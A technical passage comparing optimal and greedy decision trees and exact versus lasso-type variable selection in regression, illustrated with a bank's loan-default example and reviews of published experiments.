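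The right prediction for one leaf can depend on all the others, because the score is not a sum over leaves. Changing a leaf's prediction from "repay" to "default" raises the score only if the leaf's default rate is more than half the current score. A leaf where 35% defaulted should predict "default" if the score would otherwise be 0.6, but "repay" if it would be 0.8. A program that solves the left side of the tree first cannot yet choose between these predictions, because the score also depends on the right side.

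*Generalized Optimal Classification Trees* (Tu, Fan and Wu, 2026) builds objectives such as the F1 score into a mixed-integer model. The F1 formula multiplies two unknowns, the score and a count of cases, and linear solvers cannot handle such products directly. Tu and colleagues therefore write the count in binary, so that each product involves the score and a single 0 or 1, which a few linear constraints can represent exactly. For 1,000 loans, this takes only 11 digits. The same method works for the Matthews correlation coefficient, another measure for rare outcomes.

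Tu and colleagues also merge cases that have identical features and outcomes. One dataset of 110,204 sepsis records contains only 140 distinct combinations, so merging shrinks the part of the model that tracks the cases by a factor of nearly 800 without changing the optimal tree. When the data have few or coarse features, this removes much of the disadvantage of mixed-integer models on large datasets. In tests on 50 datasets with up to 245,057 cases, they report that their method was faster than the earlier flow method and scored better than a dynamic program designed for such objectives.

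Besides counting mistakes, dynamic programs can give some outcomes more weight than others, because weighted mistakes still add up leaf by leaf, and they can optimize some nonlinear measures. If a bank only needs an accurate tree within a size limit, a specialized program such as STreeD is the best choice. A mixed-integer solver takes longer, but it is worth using when the bank has rules that apply to the tree as a whole.

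### What "optimal" covers

A certificate applies only to the problem the analyst gave the solver, including the thresholds it could consider. If all 1,000 borrowers have different debt ratios, there are 999 places to divide them. Tu and Fan allow splits only at the deciles, which leaves nine. The best tree with nine thresholds may be slightly worse than the best tree with 999, and the certificate does not show by how much. Hu, Chen and Allen use the data to choose which thresholds to keep. They show that their selection can exclude every optimal tree when the tree has more than one level, so they claim optimality only among the thresholds that remain.

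The choice of objective matters as much. In the leaf where 36 of 180 borrowers defaulted, the loan tree predicts repayment, which is correct if all mistakes count equally. But if a default costs the bank five times as much as turning away a good borrower, predicting repayment there costs 36 × 5 = 180 units, while predicting default costs 144, one for each borrower who repaid. The tree with the fewest mistakes would then be the wrong one for the bank, even if it were certified as optimal by that measure.

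If the analyst limits the tree to one question for the 100 cases, the optimal tree splits on C and is right 60% of the time. A solver will prove within a fraction of a second that no other one-question tree is more accurate on those cases.

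## Whether an optimal tree predicts better than a greedy one

An optimal tree makes the fewest possible mistakes on the bank's past loans, but the bank will use it on future applicants. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about whether it also predicts new cases better than a greedy tree.

### The worry about searching too hard

Suppose 20 borrowers reach one part of a tree, and a program looks for a question that separates those who defaulted from those who repaid. A question unrelated to default works like a coin toss, with about a 2% chance of classifying at least 15 of the 20 correctly. The chance that at least one such question does this well is about 19% if the program tries ten, and 88% if it tries 100. The best-scoring question will still classify only about half of new borrowers correctly. A search over whole trees compares far more candidates than a greedy search, so it has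 more chances to find one that fits the training data by luck.

In *Oversearching and Layered Search in Empirical Learning*, Quinlan and Cameron-Jones (1995) reported that a more extensive search made programs that learn if-then rules less accurate on new cases in many of the real datasets they tried. They proposed starting with a greedy search and widening it in steps until a stopping rule applied. According to van der Linden and colleagues, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich concluded from these results in the same year that optimal methods are more prone to overfitting, and he recommended greedy methods with a penalty on the model's complexity. But an analyst can add the same penalty to a search over whole trees.

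The effect also depends on how the program scores a rule. Quinlan and Cameron-Jones had used one score and no truly exhaustive search. Janssen and Fürnkranz (2008), in *A Re-Evaluation of the Over-Searching Phenomenon in Inductive Rule Learning*, tried nine scores on 22 datasets, with both greedy and exhaustive searches. More search raised accuracy when the program ranked rules by their odds ratio, but lowered it when the program used a relative cost measure, which weighs the share of right cases a rule captures against the share of wrong ones. Yet however wide the search was, accuracy stayed above 80% with the relative cost measure and below 79% with the odds ratio, so the choice of score mattered more than the amount of search. Scores that worked well in a greedy search usually gained nothing from an exhaustive one.

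### Bertsimas and Dunn's 53 datasets

Bertsimas and Dunn's 2017 test on 53 datasets seemed to settle whether optimal trees predict better than greedy ones. The table gives the average percentage of correct predictions on new cases.

| Depth limit | CART | Bertsimas and Dunn's trees | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.0 | 71.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 76.2 | 78.0 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 78.8 | 79.5 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 0.6 |

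Bertsimas and Dunn report that their optimal trees beat CART by one to two points. The average gain is that large at depth two, but at the other depths the averages differ by less than one point. At depth one, CART already tries every possible split, so the small gap must come from something other than a wider search, such as the choice of objective. When Bertsimas and Dunn let CART grow much deeper, it scored 80.7%, slightly above their optimal trees at depth four.

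Bertsimas and Dunn suspected that the gain shrank at depths three and four because their solver usually ran out of time before proving a tree optimal. If so, truly optimal trees can do better at those depths than the table shows. In a student thesis, Olde repeated the comparison on 17 datasets and found no consistent advantage over CART at depths one to three.

Bertsimas and Dunn also used artificial data to argue that optimal trees do not overfit. They generated cases from a known tree and checked how well each method recovered it. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that Bertsimas and Dunn set the depth limit to the true tree's depth, which prevents the solver from overfitting by growing a tree that is too deep. A bank does not know the right depth for its loans, so this test could not show whether its tree would overfit.

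### Two studies that found the opposite

In 2021 Arman Zharmagambetov and three colleagues compared greedy trees, optimal trees and a local search called TAO. TAO did best, and CART, a greedy method, beat the optimal trees in many cases. The team doubted that the optimal trees should be called optimal.

As van der Linden and colleagues explain, the comparison allowed much larger trees for some methods than for others. CART and TAO could grow trees to depth 30. For Bertsimas and Dunn's method, the comparison used previously published scores, which only covered trees up to depth four. The exact program GOSDT ran with such a high penalty per leaf that its trees averaged at most 3.4 leaves on any dataset. It also reached its two-hour time limit on most datasets.

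That penalty is easy to set too high. GOSDT's developers tried to limit trees to $n$ leaves by setting the penalty to $1/n$ per leaf. For eight leaves, the penalty is 0.125 per leaf, so a perfect tree of that size has a total loss of 8 × 0.125 = 1. A single leaf that is wrong half the time has a total loss of only 0.5 + 0.125 = 0.625, so the solver ranks it above the perfect tree and would correctly certify a nearly useless model as optimal.

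Sullivan, Tiwari and Thrun (2023), in *MAPTree*, made a different criticism. They argue that optimal trees often overfit, especially with a generous depth limit, and that versions with a penalty per leaf often underfit. Their alternative is Bayesian. It starts with a probability for each tree $T$ before seeing the outcomes, and then looks for the tree with the highest probability given the data:

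$$P(T \mid \text{data}) \propto P(\text{outcomes} \mid T)\,P(T).$$

In the experiments, the prior probability that a node splits is 95% at the top of the tree, 67% one level down and 55% two levels down, provided a useful split remains. Larger trees therefore need stronger support from the data, and the analyst does not have to tune a size limit.

On 16 real datasets, MAPTree was either more accurate than each comparison method or about as accurate with smaller trees. Sullivan and colleagues also generated data from random trees and flipped up to a quarter of the training outcomes. Some comparison methods matched MAPTree at one noise level, but none matched it at every level.

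Van der Linden and colleagues object that Sullivan and colleagues compared MAPTree unfairly with other methods. Sullivan and colleagues averaged the results for each setting over all the datasets, whereas a competent analyst would tune the settings for each dataset. They also let MAPTree grow trees of any depth but limited the depth for the other methods, including CART. Even if the comparison were fair, its results would not be evidence for greedy growth, because a completed MAPTree search is itself exact. It certifies that no other tree has a higher probability, although the search finished on only five of the 16 datasets. The disagreement is about what a search should optimize and how to control the tree's size.

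### The same limit for both methods

The pattern behind these conflicting results goes back at least to 2007, when Nijssen and Fromont tested their exact DL8 algorithm on 20 datasets. With the same data and the same minimum number of cases per leaf, DL8 was significantly more accurate than a standard greedy program on nine datasets and less accurate on one. When the greedy program could use the original numerical data and had no minimum leaf size, it was more accurate than DL8 on most of the datasets.

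Van der Linden and colleagues therefore tested CART with and without a depth limit on 109 real datasets. They split each dataset into five parts and held out each part in turn for testing. CART and the optimal method chose from the same thresholds, at most ten per numerical variable. The team tuned the size of every tree by cross-validation within the training data. It has an interest in the result because it developed STreeD, the program that found the optimal trees, but it published the code for all the experiments.

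| Depth limit for both methods | Optimal trees' average gain over CART |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 points |
| 4 | 1.6 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |

A gain of 1.6 points would mean 16 fewer mistakes per 1,000 borrowers. All three gains were statistically significant. Unlike the 2017 gains, they did not shrink as the trees got deeper. This supports Bertsimas and Dunn's suspicion that unfinished searches had hurt their deeper trees, though the datasets were different.

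Without a depth limit, CART was marginally more accurate than the optimal trees of depth five, but its trees were about five times as large. Both sides' results were therefore real, because optimal trees are more accurate when both methods must produce small trees, but not when CART's trees can grow without limit.

Two further checks gave weaker support. In the first, van der Linden and colleagues used the original numerical values instead of ten thresholds, with ConTree as the exact program. The gains were similar, at 1.2 points for depth three and 1.4 for depth four, but not statistically significant. ConTree finished within 24 hours on 92 of the 109 datasets, and the other 17 all had more than 8,000 cases.

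The second check used balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each outcome, which suits a bank with few defaults. Optimal trees were significantly better than CART at depth three. Their 0.8-point lead at depth four was not significant. At depth five they led by 0.9 points on average, but CART had the better average rank because it won on more of the datasets. CART won those by only a few points, and the optimal trees' average was raised by large wins on a few datasets. A bank that tried both methods on one dataset could easily find CART ahead.

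### Measuring accuracy at every size

A comparison at one depth limit depends on which limit the researcher picks. As the limit rises, both methods approach an accuracy that neither can improve by adding leaves, and the optimal tree usually gets there with fewer. Van der Linden and colleagues therefore introduced the *area under the size-error curve*, which averages the error over all sizes up to a chosen maximum of $s$ leaves:

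$$\text{SE-AUC}_s = \frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}(1 - \text{acc}_i),$$

where $\text{acc}_i$ is the accuracy on test data available with at most $i$ leaves. A lower value is better. Suppose the bank accepts up to four leaves and gets these error rates on new borrowers:

| Leaves allowed | Greedy tree | Optimal tree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 20% | 17% |
| 3 | 18% (estimated) | 15% |
| 4 | 16% | 15% (smaller tree kept) |
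| Average | 18.5% | 16.75% |

CART's pruning never produced a tree with three leaves here, so the measure uses the midpoint between the errors of the next smaller and next larger trees. The optimal tree with four leaves had an error of 16%, but a sensible user would keep the tree with three leaves, which had an error of 15%, so the measure uses 15% for four leaves as well.

With a maximum of 16 leaves, optimal trees trained for accuracy scored significantly better than CART across the 109 datasets. This is the best evidence that an optimal tree gives more accuracy for its size. But the measure gives two-leaf trees as much weight as 16-leaf trees, although a bank might never consider a tree with only two leaves. It also uses the test data to decide when a smaller tree is better, whereas a real user would have to decide by cross-validation and would sometimes be wrong.

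### What the search should optimize

Van der Linden and colleagues found that it is a mistake to search for the tree with the best overall Gini index, even though the index helps CART find good trees. Suppose 100 borrowers, half of whom defaulted, reach the last question in a branch, for which the program has two candidates.

| Question | First group | Second group | Mistakes | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
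| A | 35 defaulted, 15 repaid | 15 defaulted, 35 repaid | 30 | 0.42 |
| B | 18 defaulted, 0 repaid | 32 defaulted, 50 repaid | 32 | 0.39 |

The Gini index favors B because one of its groups is pure. That preference could be useful higher up in a greedy tree, where later questions can split the other group. But no questions follow here, and B makes two more mistakes. A search over whole trees evaluates any later questions directly, so the Gini index is unnecessary as a proxy for them.

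Across the 109 datasets, with trees of up to four levels, greedy trees were significantly more accurate when they used strictly concave measures such as the Gini index or entropy. Optimal trees were significantly more accurate with measures such as the number of mistakes. This fits Janssen and Fürnkranz's finding that greedy and exhaustive searches need different scores. An exact program that minimizes the Gini index may therefore lose some of the benefit of its search.

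The experiment included the Bayesian score that MAPTree uses for its leaves. This was the only objective for which optimal trees were not significantly better than CART in the size-error comparison. But van der Linden and colleagues did not test the full MAPTree method, because they left out its prior probabilities for trees and controlled size by tuning instead.

The choice of tuning method has little effect on accuracy, but it does affect the size of the tree. Van der Linden and colleagues tried limiting the depth, limiting the number of questions, setting a minimum number of cases per leaf, penalizing each leaf, and adding imaginary cases of each outcome to every leaf so that small leaves give less certain predictions. Limiting only the depth was the fastest but produced larger trees than limiting the number of questions, which would be a drawback for a bank that chose an optimal tree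 because it wanted a small one.

### Noise

Dietterich's concern holds for untuned trees. On small samples from three large real datasets, untuned optimal trees limited to depth three were less accurate on new cases than CART trees with the same limit. After tuning, the optimal trees were consistently more accurate. Tuning made less difference on larger samples.

To control the amount of noise, van der Linden and colleagues generated data from random trees of depth three, usually with 1,000 cases, and repeated each test 1,000 times. When they added noise to the feature values, optimal trees were more accurate and smaller than CART's at every noise level. When they flipped some outcomes instead, optimal trees were again more accurate. At high levels of this outcome noise, CART without a depth limit did worst and grew much larger trees, even with a tuned pruning penalty.

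Such data favor a method that looks for small trees, because a small tree produced them. The experiments therefore also included outcomes generated from a weighted sum of the features, which a small tree can only approximate. With little noise, CART without a depth limit was more accurate than the optimal trees, though it needed many more leaves. As the noise increased, the optimal trees did better relative to CART. In these experiments, overfitting came mainly from trees that grew too large, and searching thoroughly within a well-chosen size limit did not make it worse.

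### More data

With enough data, greedy trees might predict as well as optimal ones. In 1995 Murthy and Salzberg compared greedy trees with the known trees that generated their artificial data. The greedy trees were only somewhat larger, and their accuracy hardly fell as the true trees grew, provided the amount of data grew too. Costa and Pedreira later suggested that the gap between greedy and optimal trees would close as data increased.

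Van der Linden and colleagues found that more data only partly close the gap between greedy and optimal trees. On noiseless data generated by trees with eight leaves, both methods reached 100% accuracy with more than 1,000 cases, but CART used 11 leaves. When depth was limited to one level more than the true tree needed, CART never exceeded 98%. With more data, a greedy method like CART chooses its first split more consistently, even if that split is a poor start for a small tree. Adding more variables also lowered CART's accuracy, because it made more unnecessary splits, while the optimal trees' accuracy stayed the same.

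The difference in size was much larger on Electricity, a real dataset. With 10,000 training cases, an optimal tree with eight leaves was about as accurate as a CART tree with more than a hundred. A person could check the optimal tree in a few minutes, but the CART tree would take much longer.

CART kept improving as van der Linden and colleagues added data from Electricity and two larger datasets, and with enough data it overtook the optimal trees of depth three. By then some of its trees had tens of thousands of nodes. If nobody needs to read the model, a tree that large is no more transparent than a random forest.

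### Where the results may not apply

Each of the 109 datasets had two possible outcomes, no missing values and 250 to 100,000 cases. None had more than 50 variables or more than eight numerical ones. Van der Linden and colleagues set these limits so that the exact searches would finish, but the limits exclude the problems where exact search is hardest to run. They expect similar results for problems with more than two outcomes but did not test them. They also left out regression trees, which predict quantities such as the size of a loss, and they advise caution about oblique splits.

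They also did not test TAO, the local search that did best in Zharmagambetov's comparison. A comparison with CART is a weak test of whether a bank needs an exact method, because a good local search might find trees nearly as accurate for their size in much less time.

The bank's 20 facts about each borrower could easily include more than eight numerical ones, so its data might fall outside the range of the study. With ten thresholds for each fact, the data would have 200 yes-or-no features. STreeD took seconds to find an optimal tree of depth four on artificial data with 1,000 cases and 200 features, so the bank could train an optimal tree and a greedy one on its own loans and compare them on borrowers left out of the training data.

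## Exact variable selection in regression

The bank may also want to predict an amount, such as how much it will lose on a loan. A regression on a few variables is one of the simplest readable models for that. Choosing the variables is a search problem, like choosing the splits of a tree. Statisticians have argued over whether an exact search makes the predictions better.

### The best k variables

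*Best subset selection* looks for the regression that fits the data most closely while using at most $k$ variables:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\Bigl(y_i-\sum_{j=1}^{p}x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ of the } \beta_j \text{ non-zero},$$

where $y_i$ is the outcome of case $i$, $x_{ij}$ is its value on variable $j$, and $\beta_j$ is that variable's coefficient. There are 142,506 ways to choose five variables out of 30, and a computer that fitted a million regressions a second would try them all in a fraction of a second. For the 2.6 × 10²³ ways to choose ten out of 1,000, the same computer would need more than eight billion years.

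For decades the standard software stopped at about 30 variables, and most statisticians regarded larger problems as hopeless. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder (2015), in *Best Subset Selection via a Modern Optimization Lens*, showed that a mixed-integer solver could handle hundreds of variables and thousands of cases in minutes, with a certificate of optimality. Their model gives each variable a yes-or-no unknown $z_j$ and ties it to the coefficient:

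$$-Mz_j \le \beta_j \le Mz_j, \qquad z_j\in\{0,1\}, \qquad \sum_j z_j \le k.$$

If $z_j$ is 0, both limits are zero and so is the coefficient. If $z_j$ is 1, the coefficient can take any value between $-M$ and $M$. The analyst has to supply $M$. If it is too small, such as 10 when the best model has a coefficient of 12, the solver will certify the wrong model. If it is far too large, the relaxation becomes weak, as it did for trees. With $M = 100$, a coefficient of 5 needs a $z_j$ of only 0.05, so a relaxed model that should have two variables can have 40, compared with four when $M = 10$.

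A *ridge penalty*, which adds $\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$ to the objective, allows a much tighter relaxation. The analyst replaces $\beta_j^2$ with $\beta_j^2/z_j$. This changes nothing for a real model, where $z_j$ is 1 for every variable in use. But in the relaxation, a coefficient of 5 with a $z_j$ of 0.05 incurs a penalty of 25 / 0.05 = 500 instead of 25, so the solution can no longer spread over 40 variables without a large penalty. *GPU-friendly and Linearly Convergent First-order Methods for Certifying Optimal k-sparse GLMs* (Liu, Lodi and Shafiee, 2026) describes this *perspective relaxation* as a popular way to strengthen the bounds in branch and bound.

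The bounds also improve as the penalty grows. Lucas, Meng and Mazumder (2026), in *A GPU-accelerated Nonlinear Branch-and-Bound Framework for Sparse Linear Models*, generated data with 30,000 variables and worked out which penalty would best recover the true coefficients. With a tenth of that penalty their program took 85 seconds, and with 30 times that penalty it took two seconds. But an analyst can't choose the penalty for speed alone, because too large a penalty pulls all the coefficients towards zero.

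### How the lasso shrinks what it keeps

The lasso has no yes-or-no choices to make. It minimizes

$$\frac12\sum_i\Bigl(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|,$$

which takes milliseconds on problems that can occupy a mixed-integer solver for hours. Suppose the bank uses two uncorrelated variables, debts and missed payments, scaled so that the squares of each variable's values add up to 1. Ordinary regression gives them coefficients of 10 and 3. The lasso can then treat each one separately, and for debts it minimizes $\frac12(10-\beta)^2+\lambda|\beta|$. With $\lambda = 4$, a coefficient of 10 costs 40 and dropping the variable costs 50, but a coefficient of 6 costs only 32, which is the minimum. For missed payments, zero is the cheapest choice.

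| | Debts | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 10 | 3 |
| Best single variable | 10 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 4$ | 6 | 0 |
| Lasso, $\lambda = 1$ | 9 | 2 |

The lasso moves every coefficient towards zero by $\lambda$ and removes those that would reach it. Reducing the coefficient of debts from 10 to 6 does harm if the true effect is close to 10, but it helps if noise in the data had inflated the estimate. The bank could reduce the shrinkage by lowering $\lambda$ to 1. Missed payments would then return to the model, along with any irrelevant variable whose coefficient exceeded 1 by chance. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder criticize the lasso because, when the variables are noisy and correlated, a lasso tuned to predict well tends to keep many variables that don't matter, all with reduced coefficients.

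Best subset selection is closely related to the lasso. If each $z_j$ can be a fraction, the constraints in the best subset problem are equivalent to limiting the sum of the coefficients' absolute values to $Mk$ and each absolute value to $M$. Without the second limit, this is the constrained form of the lasso.

### The signal-to-noise dispute

The *signal-to-noise ratio* is the variance in the outcome that the variables explain, divided by the variance they leave unexplained. At a ratio of $s$, even the true model explains only $s/(1+s)$ of the total variance, which is half when the ratio is 1.

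In one set of simulations, Bertsimas, King and Mazumder generated 500 cases with 100 variables, ten of which affected the outcome. Best subset selection predicted better than the lasso and stepwise regression, and it kept fewer irrelevant variables. The next best method was SparseNet, whose penalty shrinks large coefficients less than the lasso's does.

Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, replied that these simulations had too little noise. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from about 2 to 10, and at a ratio of 2 the true model explains 67% of the variance. In their experience, 50% is rare in noisy observational data and 20% may be more typical, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25. They repeated the comparison with ratios from 0.05 to 6. The table shows the ratios at which best subset selection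 began to predict better than the lasso, and how long each method took to produce its full range of models.

| Cases | Variables | Variables that matter | Best subset ahead above a ratio of | Time, best subset | Time, lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 1.22 | 3.4 seconds | 0.002 seconds |
| 500 | 100 | 5 | 0.42 | 120 minutes | 0.009 seconds |
| 50 | 1,000 | 5 | Often never | 126 minutes | 0.011 seconds |
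| 100 | 1,000 | 10 | Often never | 144 minutes | 0.019 seconds |

The first two crossover points are for equal true coefficients and a correlation of 0.35 between neighboring variables. Higher correlations typically raised the crossover ratio. The lasso was therefore ahead at the supposedly typical ratio of 0.25, even in the second setting, which suits best subset selection most.

The last two rows are less reliable. Hastie and colleagues gave the solver three minutes for each model size, whereas the 2015 study had allowed 15 to 66 minutes. With 1,000 candidate variables, the solver proved fewer than two of the 50 models in each run optimal, and one of those was the trivial model with a single variable. Some of the others may have been far from optimal. With 100 candidate variables, it proved about 18 of the 50 optimal, but Mazumder told them that for problems of this size the solver often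 finds the best model within three minutes and spends the rest of its time proving that the model is optimal.

The *relaxed lasso* performed best overall in these simulations. It selects variables with the lasso, refits them by ordinary regression, and takes a weighted average of the two sets of coefficients. In the example with debts, an equal mix of 6 and 10 gives 8. Tuning the mix on validation data lets the method shrink the coefficients heavily when the data are noisy and hardly at all when they aren't.

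The comparison with *forward stepwise selection* weakens the case for exact search more. This greedy method adds one variable at a time, always the one that most improves the fit. It did badly in the 2015 study, which chose the number of variables for forward stepwise with a formula but used validation data for the other methods. When all the methods used validation data, forward stepwise predicted about as well as best subset selection throughout. Exact search had a larger advantage over greedy search for the size-limited trees in the previous section.

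Greedy selection can still fail badly. Suppose a borrower's losses depend only on income minus spending, and that income and spending have equal variances and a correlation of 0.99. Each alone explains about 0.5% of the variance in losses, but together they explain all of it. A forward search would start with almost any other variable that was modestly correlated with losses. The simulations did not include such a case, because every non-zero coefficient was positive and no two variables were negatively correlated, so one variable never hid the effect of another. They show that greedy selection is good enough for fairly well-behaved data, but not that exact search is unnecessary.

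### Adding shrinkage to the exact search

Mazumder, Radchenko and Dedieu (2017) reached a similar conclusion about noise in *Subset Selection with Shrinkage*, which they had almost finished when the reply appeared. In their extreme example, no variable has any effect, but chance gives three uncorrelated variables estimated coefficients of 0.5, −1 and 2. Because the true coefficients are all zero, including a variable adds an error equal to the square of its estimated coefficient, which is 0.25, 1 or 4. Best subset selection with one variable picks the third because it fits best, even though it adds the most error. The lasso with $\lambda = 1.5$ would also pick the third variable, but it would shrink the coefficient to 0.5 and so reduce the error to 0.25.

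Their solution keeps the limit on the number of variables and adds a separate penalty that shrinks the coefficients:

$$\min_\beta\ \frac12\sum_i\Bigl(y_i-\sum_j x_{ij}\beta_j\Bigr)^2+\lambda\|\beta\|_q \quad\text{with at most } k \text{ non-zero coefficients}.$$

With $q = 1$ the penalty is the lasso's, and with $q = 2$ it is the square root of the ridge sum. The lasso uses one setting for both shrinkage and selection, but here the analyst can set them separately. With $\lambda = 2$, the lasso would give debts and missed payments coefficients of 8 and 1, while the same penalty with $k = 1$ would give 8 and 0.

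Mazumder and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with up to 1,000 variables, seven of which affected the outcome. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, plain best subset selection predicted worse than the lasso and ridge regression. The method predicted about as well as the better of those two and used far fewer variables than the lasso. At higher ratios, it behaved much like plain best subset selection. In another test, they used gene measurements from 72 leukemia patients and generated an artificial outcome from ten of the genes. Plain best subset selection started to overfit at four variables, and the version with the lasso's penalty predicted best. They did not compare the method with the relaxed lasso, which also combines selection with shrinkage.

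*Sparse regression* (Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys, 2019) also adds a ridge penalty but focuses more on finding the right variables. Its simulations used up to 20,000 variables, of which 10 to 100 mattered, at signal-to-noise ratios of 0.05, 1 and 6. When each method chose its number of variables using validation data, at least 80% of the variables kept by lasso-type methods were irrelevant, compared with around 15–30% for two penalties that shrink large coefficients less. The exact method and its relaxation made the fewest false discoveries. But when noise and correlation between variables were both high, a lasso-type method found more of the true variables for a given number of false ones.

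Sarwar, Sauk and Sahinidis (2020), who belonged to neither side, compared the two in *A Discussion on Practical Considerations with Sparse Regression Methodologies*. Some of the 2019 simulations gave every method the true number of relevant variables. Sarwar and colleagues think this exaggerates the lasso's weakness, since nobody knows that number in practice. When each method had to choose the number itself, the lasso selected the most true variables but also the most false ones. The paper also tests the relaxed lasso in one of the 2019 settings, with 10,000 variables and a ratio of 1, where it found more true variables than the exact method but also more false ones. A fast approximate method that combined variable selection with shrinkage did better overall than the exact method, which suggests that shrinkage helped more than proving the selection optimal.

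Theory now supports the view that the best method depends on the noise. In earlier theorems, best subset selection and the lasso came out equally good because the analysis covered only the noise level at which estimation is hardest. Ghosh, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Signal-to-noise ratio aware minimax analysis of sparse linear regression*, analyzed different noise levels separately for a very large number of variables that are independent of one another. When the signal is weak, ridge regression estimates the coefficients best, although it drops none of them. When the signal is moderate, a mixture of ridge and lasso penalties is close to the best. In both cases, the worst-case error of best subset selection without shrinkage grows without limit relative to the best achievable. The result does not cover the versions with shrinkage, and real variables are rarely independent.

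If a bank only wants accurate predictions, the relaxed lasso is a sensible default and takes almost no time to run. An exact search with shrinkage is worth the extra time if the bank wants a shorter formula with about the same accuracy, or one with fewer irrelevant variables.

### How noise affects the search time

The computing times in the 2017 comparison are out of date. In tests by Lucas and colleagues, a commercial solver took about 30 minutes on data with 1,000 cases and 10,000 variables, while their program took 24 seconds on a GPU. With 10,000 cases and 100,000 variables, their program took a little over four minutes, and the commercial solvers ran out of memory. These runs stopped once the program had proved its model was within 1% of the optimum. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) extends the approach to logistic regression and similar models, and makes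 it 10 to 100 times faster by processing many branches of the search at once.

Noise makes the search slower as well as less useful. With 3,000 cases, 30,000 variables and a signal-to-noise ratio of 2, the program by Lucas and colleagues finished in 59 seconds. At a ratio of 1 it took 217 seconds, and at 0.5 it had not finished after four hours and about 100,000 subproblems. With 10,000 cases, however, it finished in 80 seconds even at 0.5. *Sparse High-Dimensional Regression* (2017) had reported that these problems become easier as the sample grows, contrary to what complexity theory might suggest. When the right variables are clear from the data, the solver can reject the alternatives quickly.

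Exact search is still compute-intensive, according to *ParaDeAl* (2026), a paper on faster approximate methods. But the bank could try every subset of its 20 variables, since there are only about a million.

### Scores with whole-number points

Some organizations want a model that people can work out in their heads. A *scoring system* gives a few whole-number points for each fact about a case and converts the total into a risk, as in the seizure score that doctors can remember from its name. RiskSLIM, a method by Berk Ustun and Cynthia Rudin, finds such scores with mixed-integer optimization. It minimizes

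$$\frac1n\sum_i\log\Bigl(1+e^{-y_i\left(w_0+\sum_j w_jx_{ij}\right)}\Bigr)+C\times(\text{number of non-zero } w_j),$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for a default and −1 for a repaid loan, and each $w_j$ must be a whole number in a small range, such as −5 to 5. The first term is the usual loss for logistic regression, which is largest for confident predictions that turn out wrong. The second charges a price $C$ for every variable, so a variable stays in the score only if it lowers the average loss by more than $C$.

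An easier approach is to fit an ordinary logistic regression and round its weights, but this can distort the model's predictions. Suppose the bank's regression has a starting value of −2 and weights of 1.45 for a missed payment, 1.05 for debts above 40% of income and 0.95 for a job held under six months. All three weights round to 1, so a missed payment counts no more than a new job. For a borrower whose only problem is a missed payment, the predicted risk drops from 37% to 27%. A weight of 0.4 would round to 0, even though four facts with that weight could together matter more than a missed payment.

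FasterRisk, which Jiachang Liu and colleagues published in 2022, multiplies the weights by a common factor before rounding. Doubling them gives 2.9, 2.1 and 1.9, which round to 3, 2 and 2, and the starting value becomes −4. To get the log-odds of default, the bank subtracts 4 from a borrower's points and divides by 2.

| Total points | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of default | 12% | 27% | 38% | 50% | 62% | 82% |

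Our applicant gets 3 points for the missed payment and 2 for her debts, so her risk is 62%. If the record of the missed payment is wrong, she has 2 points and a risk of 27%. A borrower with only a missed payment has a risk of 38%, close to the 37% from the original regression.

FasterRisk tries several scaling factors and rounds the weights one at a time, so that later roundings can offset errors from earlier ones. Because it starts from an approximate search for good sparse regressions, it is much faster than RiskSLIM but offers no certificate of optimality. As Liu and Lodi note, it also produces many accurate scores that use different variables, so users can reject any that make no sense to them.

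### Regression trees

A single formula works badly if missed payments raise losses only among borrowers with high debts, unless the analyst adds that combination as a variable. A *regression tree* can represent the combination directly. Each leaf predicts an amount, usually the average outcome of its training cases, and the objective is to minimize the total squared error. This total is the sum of the errors in each leaf, so the two sides of a split can be optimized separately and dynamic programming works as it does for classification.

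In *Piecewise Constant and Linear Regression Trees* (2024), van den Bos, van der Linden and Demirović use this to find optimal regression trees. They speed up the bottom two levels with a shortcut like MurTree's. The squared error of a leaf with $n$ cases is

$$\sum_i y_i^2-\frac{1}{n}\Bigl(\sum_i y_i\Bigr)^2,$$

so the program needs only the number of cases, the sum of their outcomes and the sum of the squares. For three loans with losses of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, working in thousands, this gives 56 − 144/3 = 8, the same as measuring each loan's distance from the average of 4. The program can therefore score a leaf without going back to the individual loans. Other versions put a linear formula in each leaf instead of an average. The new methods were at least ten times as fast as earlier exact ones and predicted new cases similarly well or better.

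It is hard to say how these exact methods rank among readable models for predicting amounts. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, additive models did best on the 137 regression datasets. The comparison included the lasso and greedy trees, but not best subset selection or optimal regression trees.

### Correlated variables and the meaning of a selected set

As with additive models, replacing one variable in a sparse regression with a closely correlated one may hardly change the fit. If credit-card balances could replace total debts in the bank's best formula with almost no loss of fit, the solver would still certify the formula with debts as optimal, and a manager who read it could easily conclude that card balances don't matter.

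*Bad estimation, good prediction* (2025) gives an example in which two lasso models with no variables in common predict nearly equally well. Its simulated data had 10,000 variables that reflected the same hidden factors, each with its own noise. A lasso was fitted, every variable it selected was deleted, and a second lasso was fitted to the rest. The error on new cases rose from 0.152 to 0.165. After four rounds of deletions it was 0.279, so the later sets were clearly worse.

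Bertsimas, Pauphilet and Van Parys point out that a ridge penalty makes the choice of variables more stable, but it cannot show which of two nearly identical variables affects the outcome. Liu and Lodi's program can instead collect every set of $k$ variables whose fit is close to the best. If debts appeared in all of those sets, the bank would have good reason to think that no other variable it holds could replace them. If half the sets used card balances instead, the bank could choose whichever variable was cheaper to check or easier to explain to an applicant.

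## How much accuracy a small tree gives up to an ensemble

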